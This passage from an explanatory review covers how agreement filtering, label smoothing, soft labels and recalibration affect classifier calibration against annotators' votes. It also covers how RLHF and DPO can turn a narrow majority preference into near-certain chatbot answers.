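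Medical images gave a similar result. In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis*, Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2021) had seven pathologists classify 3,152 images of colon growths as benign or precancerous. A network trained on all the training images had an AUC (the probability of ranking a random precancerous image above a random benign one) of 84.5%. Dropping only the images with 4–3 votes gave 85.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Training only on unanimous images gave 79.9%, though that training set was also much smaller.

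Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result for strict filters in *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, which used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Their training sets were all the same size, with 700 images for each of 17 kinds of animal, but required 100%, 90% or 66% of volunteers to agree on a label. They tested the networks on about 10,000 other images labelled by an expert. The loosest filter gave the best overall accuracy, and its advantage was largest on images that had divided the volunteers. The strictest set contained some duplicates because a few species had too few unanimous images, which may have put it at a small disadvantage. The same pattern appeared, but more weakly, in a second collection of photographs.

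These results conflict less than they first seem to. A 66% threshold still excludes near ties, so in all three newer studies, leaving out the closest votes and keeping the milder disagreements did little harm or some good. The wildlife photographs also have a correct answer. An image of a half-hidden zebra may divide volunteers, but if two thirds say "zebra", the label is probably right and the network learns what a half-hidden zebra looks like. A 3–2 vote on whether a tweet is offensive is much weaker evidence for a label, and there may be no single correct one.

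Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, also found that difficult examples can be valuable, but they defined difficulty by a model's behaviour. They trained RoBERTa-large on a dataset and recorded the probability it gave to each example's label after every pass through the data. Examples whose probability varied a lot counted as "ambiguous", and those whose probability stayed high counted as easy. They then trained new models, each on a third of the data. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the most ambiguous third gave 78.7% accuracy, a random third 73.3% and the easiest third about 69%. On a separate test from a different source, the ambiguous third gave 87.6%, compared with 86.0% for the whole dataset. The model learned nothing from the most ambiguous 17% of the data alone, but it trained successfully when a tenth of those examples were replaced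 with easy ones.

None of these five comparisons measured calibration. F1 and accuracy depend only on the predicted labels, and AUC depends only on how a model ranks the images, so filtering could raise a model's confidence in an answer from 70% to 99% without changing any of these scores.

The ideal experiment would use a dataset with many votes per example and compare a model trained on high-agreement examples with one trained on an equally large random sample. It would measure both models' ECE against sampled labels and KL divergence from the votes, using an unfiltered test set because filtering for agreement would also make the test easier. Leonardelli and colleagues collected new votes on 1,173 tweets from a well-known offensive-language detection competition and found that over 90% had unanimous or 4–1 votes. The competing systems averaged an F1 of 0.92 on the unanimous tweets but only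 0.66 on the 3–2 ones.

### Telling errors from ambiguity

Ideally, a dataset builder would remove careless errors and keep real ambiguity, but agreement alone doesn't separate the two. *AdaptEvo* (2026) describes a dataset of 3,395 examples, each labelled by four people, in which the language model Kimi-K3 assessed whether the reference label was well supported. It rated the label as ambiguous or unsupported for 27% of the examples where all four people agreed, and as supported for 43% of the examples where they didn't. Language models can't reliably judge which labels are correct, but these figures suggest that keeping only unanimous examples retains some doubtful labels and discards some good ones.

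The most direct way to separate labelling mistakes from real disagreement is to ask annotators why they chose a label and later ask whether they still stand by it, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did for VariErr. Someone who clicked the wrong button will usually reject the label on a second look, while someone who read the sentence differently will probably defend it. This takes a lot of work. For 500 items, their four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations and made 7,732 judgements about them, or about 15 per item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the same errors. The language model GPT-4 did best, but it was still worse than people. *EVADE* (2025) extends this work by using language models to write explanations for labels and then check them.

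A cheaper method is to train a model and look for examples whose labels it gives a low probability. Swayamdipta and colleagues built a simple detector this way and checked some of its results by hand. Among the SNLI examples they checked, 76% of those the detector flagged were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of those it didn't flag. The detector didn't distinguish mislabelled examples from ambiguous ones.

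In a bachelor's thesis, *Understanding Label Errors and Ambiguous Samples in Earth Observation Benchmarks*, Chen (2026) tried to separate label errors from ambiguous images in a set of 27,000 satellite images. Confident learning, which compares each label with the probabilities from a model that hasn't trained on that image, flagged 425 of them. Manual review found that only 56 were clear errors, while 149 were ambiguous and 220 had acceptable labels. Removing the errors and the ambiguous images gave the best average F1 score, but removing all 425 gave a lower score than removing none. The differences were small, as one would expect with so few images removed.

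Automatic removal seems most useful when a dataset has many bad labels. In *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), confident learning flagged 35% of the examples in one small text dataset, and removing them raised F1 from 0.644 to 0.658. This was the only improvement in any experiment. On the largest dataset, where the method flagged under 4% of the examples, removing them didn't help.

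Automatically removing suspected label errors can also cause the same overconfidence as an agreement filter, even when each example has only one label. Suppose a dataset contains 100 similar blurry photographs, and single annotators have labelled 70 of them "cat" and 30 "dog". A well-calibrated model gives each photograph a 70% chance of being labelled "cat", so the "dog" labels look the least probable and a detector is likely to flag them first. If the builder deletes 20 of these as noise, although they reflect legitimate disagreement, 70 of the remaining 80 photographs are labelled "cat", and a new model learns a probability of 87.5% instead of 70%.

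When several votes are available, a builder can avoid much of this by removing individual votes instead of whole examples. For the photograph with four votes for "cat" and one for "dog", if the fifth annotator admits to a slip, the builder deletes that vote and the target becomes 100% cat. If the annotator points out that the ears look like a dog's, the target stays at 80% cat and 20% dog. The builder should check the "cat" votes just as carefully, because people also click on the popular answer by mistake, and checking only minority votes can only move the target towards the majority.

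## Can label smoothing or later recalibration replace human soft labels?

Kohli tested whether label smoothing, which is free, could replace expensive annotator votes, using the 3,113 sentence pairs in ChaosNLI that have 100 votes each. Smoothing brought a model's probabilities closer to the votes on average, but it didn't help the model tell disputed items from clear ones.

Kohli used 2,179 pairs for training, 467 for choosing settings and 467 for testing. The model was DeBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to RoBERTa. It had already been trained on the task using other datasets with single labels. Kohli trained it further on majority labels, on majority labels smoothed at one of five strengths (α from 0.05 to 0.5), or on the vote distributions themselves. The majority and soft labels came from the same 100 votes, so any advantage of soft labels couldn't come just from correcting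 mistakes in the old labels.

The table includes two new measures. Vote calibration error groups items by the probability the model gives a label, then compares each group's average probability with its average vote share for that label. Entropy correlation measures whether the model spreads out its probabilities on the items people disagree on. It is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship.

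| Training target | ECE against majority labels | Vote calibration error | KL divergence from the votes | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 3.6% | 9.0% | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.05 | 4.7% | 7.7% | 0.199 | 0.489 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.1 | 4.9% | 6.4% | 0.182 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.2 | 7.7% | 5.2% | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 9.9% | 5.0% | 0.177 | 0.460 |
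| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 20.1% | 6.8% | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Human soft label | 9.8% | 3.1% | 0.136 | 0.643 |

All the models matched the majority label on 76% to 78% of examples. The model trained on majority labels had the best ECE against those labels but the worst vote calibration error, which is expected because the two measures use different targets.

At its best, smoothing achieved a little over half of the improvement in KL divergence that soft labels brought. Kohli cites Wang and colleagues (2022), who concluded that smoothing and temperature scaling let language models capture human disagreement without extra votes. They judged this mainly by average distance from the votes, and Kohli's results partly agree with theirs on that kind of measure. But no smoothing strength raised the entropy correlation by more than 0.002.

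KL divergence slightly favors the soft-label model, which was trained to minimize it. Entropy correlation is the fairer comparison because none of the models were trained on it. The gap also remained when Kohli made soft labels from 80 of the annotators and scored the models against the other 20 (0.577 for soft labels and at most 0.417 for smoothing). The gap was larger with RoBERTa (0.615 and at most 0.366).

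### Why smoothing can't find the disputed items

With three labels and α = 0.3, label smoothing gives every item a target of 80% for the majority label and 10% for each of the others. A model that learned this target exactly would have a KL divergence of 0.22 on an item with unanimous votes and 0.11 on one with votes split 62–25–13. Raising α to 0.5 changes the target to about 67–17–17, which lowers the divergence on the split item to 0.02 but raises it on the unanimous item to 0.41. No single α suits both items, and the targets don't show which item the annotators disagreed on.

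Kohli found the same trade-off after dividing the test items into thirds by how much people disagreed.

| Training target | KL divergence, least disputed third | Middle third | Most disputed third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Human soft label | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing even beat soft labels on the most disputed third, but its error on the clearest third was more than twice as large.

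The model trained on majority labels still had an entropy correlation of 0.487, so its entropy partly reflected which items were disputed, probably because similar items had received different majority labels. Label smoothing doesn't add to this information and may blur it. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained an image network on 8,000 CIFAR-10H photographs. The rank correlation between the network's entropy and that of the votes was 0.29 with majority labels, 0.21 with label smoothing and 0.39 with soft labels. Smoothing still improved cross-entropy against the votes, from 0.73 to 0.63, but soft labels reduced it further, to 0.51.

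This also explains why smoothing looked so effective in the CIFAR-10S study, where it reduced calibration error about as much as human labels did. Collins and colleagues conceded that automated methods are already powerful, which is true if the goal is to lower a network's average confidence.

### How many votes does each measure need?

Kohli then repeated the soft-label training with votes from only some of the annotators. The percentages below show how much of the improvement from using all 100 votes instead of majority labels remained with fewer votes.

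| Votes per item | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

About ten votes per item are enough for most of the gain in KL divergence, while entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. Even three votes did better on both measures than any amount of label smoothing, which is consistent with Pavlovic and colleagues' success with about six annotators per image.

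A few votes are usually enough to estimate roughly what share of annotators would choose the top label, and that share affects KL divergence the most. They are much less reliable for detecting whether an item is disputed. If an item splits 62–25–13, three annotators will all agree about a quarter of the time, making the item look undisputed. With ten annotators, this happens less than 1% of the time.

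Smoothing the vote counts does help when votes are scarce. Kohli added a third of a vote to each label before calculating the shares, so a 7–3–0 split became about 67%, 30% and 3% instead of 70%, 30% and 0%. With ten votes per item, this lowered KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, almost the same as with 100 votes. Unlike ordinary label smoothing, this method starts from each item's own votes and only stops the model from learning that a label is impossible because nobody in a small group chose it.

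Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found another way to use few votes. They trained a network on one vote per photograph at a time, redrawing it from five votes on every pass. The network's cross-entropy against the full vote distribution was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for soft labels made from the same number of votes. In a separate test, redrawing the label every 50 passes instead of every pass raised cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.67.

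An aggregation model is a poor substitute for more votes if the goal is to match how people's votes split. Kohli applied one such model, Dawid–Skene, to two collections of conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. It assigned more than 99% probability to one answer on over 90% of the items in each collection, because it treats disagreement among raters as error.

These vote counts come from one task with three labels, though Kohli saw the same pattern on one of the safety collections, where three votes gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The experiment kept the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether a developer with money for 10,000 votes should buy ten votes on each of 1,000 items or two on each of 5,000. Kohli always used all 100 votes on the validation items to decide when to stop training, so a project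 with only ten votes on every item, including the validation items, might do slightly worse.

### Temperature scaling on majority labels

Recalibration adjusts the probabilities of a trained model. Temperature scaling, the simplest version, uses a single number, which the developer has to fit to a set of labels. If those are majority labels, temperature scaling can move the model's confidence in the wrong direction.

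This happened on Tao and colleagues' artificial dataset, where annotators split 70–30 on the middle cluster of points. The temperature fitted to majority labels was 0.62, which sharpened the network's probabilities and raised its ECE against sampled labels from 6.3% to 9.6%.

Suppose the network gives the majority label 80% and the other label 20% at some point in the middle cluster. Its log-odds are 1.39, and dividing by the temperature of 0.62 raises them to 2.24, a probability of about 90%. The penalty against the majority label is −log q, where q is the network's confidence in that label, so 90% scores better than 80%. The penalty against the votes, which split 70/30, is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. Getting from 80% to 70% would take a temperature of about 1.6.

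Every disputed item on which the network predicts the majority label lowers the temperature, and only the network's mistakes, measured against majority labels, raise it. The artificial network made few mistakes and was slightly underconfident by that standard, so the temperature fell overall. More flexible methods didn't help. Platt scaling, which also adjusts each label separately, and histogram binning, which replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level, both left ECE against sampled labels at about 9.7%.

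Real networks are usually overconfident even against majority labels, so a temperature fitted to those labels lowers their confidence, but not enough. For an image network tested on CIFAR-10H, the temperature was 2.03 when fitted to majority labels and 3.18 when fitted to the human votes.

### Recalibrating on votes

Tao and colleagues' remedy keeps the trained model and changes the labels used for recalibration. They fitted the temperature either to the full vote distributions or to one sampled label per item. They also tried a more flexible map, in which each label's new score is a weighted sum of all the old scores plus a constant. The table gives ECE against sampled labels on items they didn't use for fitting.

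| Recalibration method | Labels used for fitting | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| One temperature | Majority labels | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| Flexible map | Majority labels | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| One temperature | Smoothed majority labels | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| One temperature | One sampled label per item | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| One temperature | All votes | 1.5% | 3.2% |
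| Flexible map | All votes | 1.3% | 2.6% |

The choice of labels mattered far more than the method. With majority labels, the flexible map and a version that gave each item its own temperature both did slightly worse than a single temperature.

One vote per item was enough because the temperature is a single number estimated from thousands of items, so the randomness in individual votes averages out. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 photographs were enough to get ECE below 2%. A developer could therefore ask a different randomly chosen person to label each of a few hundred examples, which is far cheaper than collecting soft labels for a training set. The examples must not have passed through an agreement filter. If one person labeled them all, the temperature would reflect that person's habits.

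The smoothed version in the table uses no individual votes at all. Tao and colleagues took the average probability that the model did not give to the majority label, smoothed every majority label by that amount, and fitted the temperature to the result. This worked surprisingly well, but it relies on the model's average doubt being similar to the annotators'. On a dataset of skin lesions, it only lowered one network's ECE from 17.0% to 15.5%, because the fitted temperature was much too high. (The annotators in that test were simulated, so the exact figures mean little.)

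A fixed amount of smoothing is riskier, because the right amount depends on how much people disagree on average, which majority labels don't show. Smoothing the majority labels by 10% before fitting lowered ECE on ChaosNLI from 10.6% to 6.5% but raised it on CIFAR-10H from 3.9% to 7.4%. CIFAR-10H has ten labels, so 10% smoothing gives the majority label a target of 91%, below its average vote share of about 95%. ChaosNLI has three labels, so the target is 93%, far above the average vote share there.

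Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to annotators' votes for three image networks and three language models, testing the language models on both parts of ChaosNLI. In all nine comparisons, the vote-fitted temperature was higher and gave a better Brier score against the votes. Dogah chose that temperature to minimize the Brier score, so the size of the improvement is more informative than its direction. The improvement was only 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H, where most images are easy, but 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI. Some of the larger improvement may come from the choice of items. Dogah fitted the majority-label temperatures on a separate validation set and the vote-fitted ones on half of ChaosNLI, which consists of unusually disputed pairs.

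The CIFAR-10H result is also a reason not to rely on ECE alone, because a model can get its average confidence right while its probabilities on individual images remain nearly as far from the votes as before. For a medium-sized image network, the better temperature lowered the Brier score only from 0.139 to 0.136, while Tao and colleagues' better temperature cut ECE on the same dataset by about two thirds.

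### How much does retraining add?

In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) compared recalibration directly with training on annotators' votes. They used 9,553 Instagram comments that most annotators considered cyberbullying. Five people rated each comment, and the task was to predict how their ratings split between "mild", "moderate" and "severe". All five chose the same severity for only 4% of the comments.

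The researchers trained two otherwise identical DeBERTa models, one on majority labels and one on the vote distributions. They recalibrated both with a flexible map like Tao and colleagues', which has 12 parameters for three labels. The Brier scores below compare the models' predictions with the votes on comments from threads the models had not trained on.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
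| The same, with a temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
| The same, with the map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| The same, with the map fitted to the votes | 0.144 |
| Trained on the votes, not recalibrated | 0.155 |
| Trained on the votes, with the map fitted to the votes | 0.137 |
| Estimated score of a perfect model | 0.069 |

Recalibrating the old model on the votes lowered its Brier score by 0.150. Retraining it on the votes as well would have lowered the score by only another 0.007, and recalibration alone did slightly better than retraining alone. Most of the gain did not require vote distributions, because the original model was so overconfident that a temperature fitted to majority labels lowered its score from 0.294 to 0.182.

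Even a perfect model would score above zero here because five votes are a small sample. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment moderate and 40% severe, five of them will often split 4–1 or 2–3. A model that correctly predicted 60–40 would have an average Brier score of 0.096 against such votes. Bisharat and colleagues averaged this sampling noise over the comments and estimated that a perfect model would score 0.069. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since their calculation treats each comment's five votes as the whole population's opinion, and small samples tend to be more unanimous than the population. By their estimate, recalibration on the votes closed 67% of the gap between the original model and a perfect one, and adding retraining brought this to 70%.

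A single temperature fitted to the votes reached a Brier score of only 0.161, so the map's additional parameters helped. A temperature can only spread out or concentrate the probabilities a model already gives, whereas the map can also learn how people usually disagree. For example, when the majority called a comment mild, 96% of the dissenting votes were for "moderate". As in Tao and colleagues' study, one vote per comment was enough to fit the map, and the Brier score was 0.146 with either one vote or five.

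Bisharat and colleagues repeated the test on two other datasets and found that the benefit of recalibration varied. They again measured how much of the gap to a perfect model each step closed.

| Dataset | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Map fitted to votes | Training on votes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying severity | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| Irony (EPIC) | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| Abuse of chatbots (ConvAbuse) | 27% | 22% | 32% |

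On ConvAbuse, most of the gap remained after recalibration, and the map did worse than a single temperature. That task has five labels, so the map has 30 parameters instead of 12 and may have fit noise. Training on votes added a small improvement on all three datasets.

### What recalibration can't recover

Kohli concludes that cheap methods can't replace all the information in annotators' votes, while Bisharat and colleagues advise developers to recalibrate instead of retraining. These conclusions are compatible because the studies emphasize different measures.

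Recalibration applies a fixed rule to a model's output. If a model gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% on two photographs, any temperature or other recalibration map will give both the same new probabilities, even if people agree about one photograph and are divided on the other. Those probabilities can be right on average, but not for both photographs. Training on soft labels can teach the model to give them different probabilities if something in the pixels distinguishes them.

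In Kohli's results, the best smoothed model had a KL divergence from the votes of 0.161 after recalibration with a temperature fitted to those votes. The original majority-label model had a divergence of 0.226, and a soft-label model recalibrated the same way had 0.127. Smoothing and recalibration together therefore achieved about two thirds of the reduction that soft labels and recalibration did. But the smoothed model's entropy correlation was still lower, at 0.494 compared with 0.654 for the soft-label model.

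The cyberbullying results also mostly reflect averages. Bisharat and colleagues replaced each of the majority-trained model's predictions with the average vote distribution for the predicted label, so every comment the model labeled "mild" got the same probabilities. This crude lookup scored 0.154, about as well as the vote-trained model did before recalibration.

Training on votes didn't teach that model which comments were disputed, either. The rank correlation between its entropy and that of the votes was 0.12, the same as for a model trained on majority labels, and its entropy was barely better than chance at picking out contested comments. This may not contradict Kohli's result, because the datasets are very different. Five votes measure disagreement on a single comment poorly, and the noise affects both the training targets and the score. Almost every comment was disputed, so there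 were few clear ones for comparison. The text may also contain little evidence of how strangers will divide over an insult. An advantage from soft labels was therefore much less likely to show up in Bisharat and colleagues' dataset than in ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per item.

If a developer only needs confidence to be right on average, recalibrating on a modest set of random votes is better value. A developer who wants to know which items people will disagree on needs soft labels in training, preferably with 20 or more votes each, and should check on separate data that the model has learned to identify those items.

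### Does it matter why people disagree?

A temperature that varies between items might do better than a fixed one if the model can predict from the input how uncertain its output should be. Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022) tested this in *Scaling and Disagreements* on five datasets with different sources of disagreement. They trained each network on soft labels while it learned how strongly to scale its scores for each input. Ordinary temperature scaling uses one number for all inputs and leaves the network unchanged.

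| Dataset | Main source of disagreement | Accuracy without → with scaling | Cross-entropy against soft labels without → with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe (outdoor scenes) | Overlapping categories | 85.0% → 86.3% | 1.67 → 1.66 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | Ambiguous language | 80.0% → 80.0% | 1.27 → 1.55 |
| Phrase Detectives (whether a text has already mentioned something) | Ambiguity and carelessness | 93.0% → 93.0% | 0.47 → 0.40 |
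| CIFAR-10H | Blurry images | 66.6% → 63.9% | 1.11 → 1.22 |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | Annotators' views | 77.8% → 76.8% | 0.59 → 0.64 |

Accuracy is against reference labels, except on ArMIS, where it is against the majority label of three annotators.

Scaling helped on LabelMe, where a photograph of a skyscraper fits both "tall building" and "inside city" and annotators have to pick one. It hurt on ArMIS, whose three annotators were chosen to represent liberal, moderate and conservative views. Uma and colleagues suggest that the method works when disagreement resembles random choice and fails when it comes from annotators' biases. This is plausible, because a network can detect a tall building and a city in a photograph but can't infer an annotator's politics from a tweet. But the evidence is thin, because each cause is represented by only one dataset, the ArMIS test set had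 145 tweets, and scaling also hurt on CIFAR-10H, where the uncertainty is clearly visible in the image.

Bisharat and colleagues' test on EPIC, which records annotators' gender, is better evidence that simple repairs miss differences between groups. Men's and women's majority labels differed on 26% of the texts. Recalibrating on the votes lowered the Brier score from 0.283 to 0.212 against men's votes and from 0.318 to 0.249 against women's. Training on the votes improved both scores slightly more, to 0.205 and 0.244, but left the gap between the groups almost unchanged. Both models predict one distribution per text, so neither can match both groups when men's and women's votes are distributed differently.

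## Does preference training make language models overstate agreement?

Developers train a classifier to predict the label people would choose, but they train a chatbot to give the answers people prefer. Preference training can lead a chatbot to assign near certainty to an answer that only 60% of people prefer, even if the developers keep every vote in the training data.

### How preference training works

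A language model starts out as a text predictor, which assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with examples of good answers and go on to train the model on human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, divide RLHF into three steps:

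1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. A separate *reward model* learns from these choices to give each answer a score, called its reward.
3. The developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The penalty is the KL divergence of the new model's probabilities from the starting model's, multiplied by a number β. A small β lets the model move far from the starting model. Slocum and colleagues say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and ideally produces the same result.

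### How 60% of people become 98% of answers

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and a share p of people prefer A. The reward model turns the two rewards into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The gap r(A) − r(B) is therefore the predicted log-odds that someone prefers A. Training on individual votes with cross-entropy makes the prediction match the share p of votes for A, so the gap becomes log(p/(1 − p)). If 60% of people prefer A, the gap is 0.41. Up to this point, the reward model describes the split correctly.

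The exaggeration comes in the third step. Let q be the new model's probability of giving answer A, and q₀ the starting model's. The developer wants the q that maximizes the average reward minus the penalty:

q r(A) + (1 − q) r(B) − β [q log(q/q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

The slope of this expression is zero at the maximum, which gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(q₀/(1 − q₀)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

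A β of 0.1 thus makes the reward gap count ten times over. Putting in log(p/(1 − p)) for the gap and undoing the logarithms gives

final odds of A = starting odds of A × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues prove the same result in slightly different notation. In their example, when 80% of people prefer one answer and β is 0.1, the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time.

A 60% majority has odds of 1.5, and training with β = 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, which is about 58. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives the majority answer, A, about 98% of the time. If the starting model gives A only 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 86% of the time. To reproduce the 60–40 split from an even start, β would have to be 1, at least ten times its usual value.

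Voting and filtering raise the share for A before the reward model is trained on the data. The table assumes five independent votes per pair, many similar pairs that the reward model can't distinguish, equal starting probabilities for A and B, and a β of 0.1.

| Comparisons used for training | Share for A that the reward model learns, if 60% prefer A | How often the final model gives A | The same, if 55% prefer A |
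|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 60.0% | 98.3% | 88.1% |
| Majority labels | 68.3% | 99.95% | 97.7% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 88.4% | over 99.9999% | 99.996% |

The unanimity filter multiplies the log-odds by five and preference training multiplies them by ten, so together they multiply them by 50. But with an ordinary β, preference training alone causes most of the visible exaggeration. Even without a filter, the model would answer B to the 60–40 question only about once in 59 times on average. The filter has a larger practical effect when the split is close to even.

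This sharpening is sometimes desirable. If 40% of people chose B because they overlooked a factual mistake in it, the developer wants the model to choose A nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues accept this for one of their own datasets, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably in large part because of random error. But the formula sharpens disagreements over values in exactly the same way.

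It also describes an idealized endpoint of training for a single prompt with two answers. Real training stops earlier, and a real reward model has to estimate preferences for prompts that nobody rated.

### Separating variety from the starting point

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of minority answers to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would make the loss worse, because the exponent 1/β grows as the penalty's weight β shrinks. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximizing average reward causes the collapse and that the penalty only counteracts it. In their analysis, a well-rewarded answer gets a larger update the more often the model already gives it, so if one of two equally good answers is more common by chance, its lead can grow.

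Both accounts fit the formula. The narrower complaint from Slocum and colleagues is that β controls two things at once, how varied the answers are and how closely the model sticks to its starting point. Their remedy, *Soft Preference Learning*, gives each its own weight, with α for the entropy of the answers and β for closeness to the starting model:

final odds of A = (starting odds of A)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

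Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, an α of 1 reproduces the 60–40 split, and an α of 0.2 makes it give A 88% of the time.

The calibration test compared versions of Mistral-7B, a small open language model, before preference training, after DPO, and after Soft Preference Learning with several values of α. It used two multiple-choice tests with answer keys, MMLU (academic subjects) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), and took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D as its confidence. DPO clearly increased expected calibration error. Raising α in Soft Preference Learning brought the error below its level before preference training, at similar accuracy.

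A separate test of variety used 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than raising the DPO model's sampling temperature, which soon produced garbled text. On the hardest school maths problems, with 128 attempts at each, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10%, but DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

Quality fell at the highest values of α, and the best results came from a setting between ordinary RLHF and the one that would match the votes. The calibration test is good evidence that preference training can cause overconfidence and that changing the penalty can reduce it. But the test used questions with right answers, so it doesn't show that the adjusted model's probabilities match the split of opinion in a divided public.

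### Do reward models learn how divided people are?

The derivation assumes that the reward model has learned the 60–40 split, but there is good reason to doubt this. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual votes in two datasets of chatbot comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters disagreed on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The original public version of HelpSteer2 had only about 10,000 pairs because its builders had removed those with high disagreement.

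The researchers then sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement is legitimate, so an agreement filter would remove far more than mistakes. But much of it is about style. When preference training amplifies a small majority on these pairs, the usual result is probably a chatbot with a fixed preference for a certain length and layout, which matters less than a fixed view on a moral question.

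Reward models' scores barely reflected disagreement among raters. In one model, trained to predict aggregated helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale, the gap between the two answers' scores averaged 1.57 points when raters agreed, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small gaps could identify the pairs with strong disagreement. Conventional reward models had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

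Training on every vote instead of majority labels didn't fix this. It made the standard reward model less decisive in general, lowering its average probability for the preferred answer from 79% to 67% on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed. The model's AUC for finding disputed pairs was 0.44, compared with 0.46 when it was trained on majority labels. Label smoothing had much the same effect on classifiers. Kohli's results suggest that four votes per pair may be too few to teach a model which pairs people dispute.

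A reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer did better, with AUCs of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another, which predicts the distribution of ratings, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. A developer who used either model to find pairs that annotators disagree on would still make many mistakes.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared vote shares with majority labels as targets for otherwise similar reward models. Majority labels produced larger reward gaps, as the derivation predicts. Their effect on calibration depended on the test. For models trained on MultiPref, majority labels gave a worse Brier score than vote shares on one benchmark (0.295 versus 0.236) but a better one on another (0.194 versus 0.209). When the researchers used these reward models to train a small language model, the reward model built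 on majority labels soon led to answers that a stronger reward model scored lower.

### What if the raters are almost evenly split?

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, varied the amount of disagreement in the training data while keeping the questions the same. The questions were everyday decisions with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The researchers trained Llama-3.1, an open language model, to favor one side. In the unanimous version, the favored side won every training comparison. In the other two, they reversed the preference on 25% or 45% of the questions.

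The score was how often the model gave the favored side's answer the higher probability on new questions. It was 50% before training because the results were averaged over separate models trained towards each side.

| Training comparisons won by the favored side | Strong penalty (β = 0.2) | Very weak penalty (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

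With a weak penalty, 25% dissent made no difference. The reward models had learned a general rule from the majority and scored its side higher on nearly every question, including new ones. At 55%, they were close to chance, and the language model shifted less.

At ordinary settings, the effect was also smaller than the formula might suggest. With a β of 0.1 and unanimous comparisons, the score reached only 57%. The reward models had only brief training on a few hundred pairs, so the reward gaps were small, and the language model often had a strong initial leaning the other way. At a β of 0.01, the score was 91%.

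This experiment comes closest to a controlled test of agreement in preference training, but it measured only which answer the model favored, not how strongly. Each question also had a single preference label, so the researchers could not filter individual pairs by how much annotators agreed.

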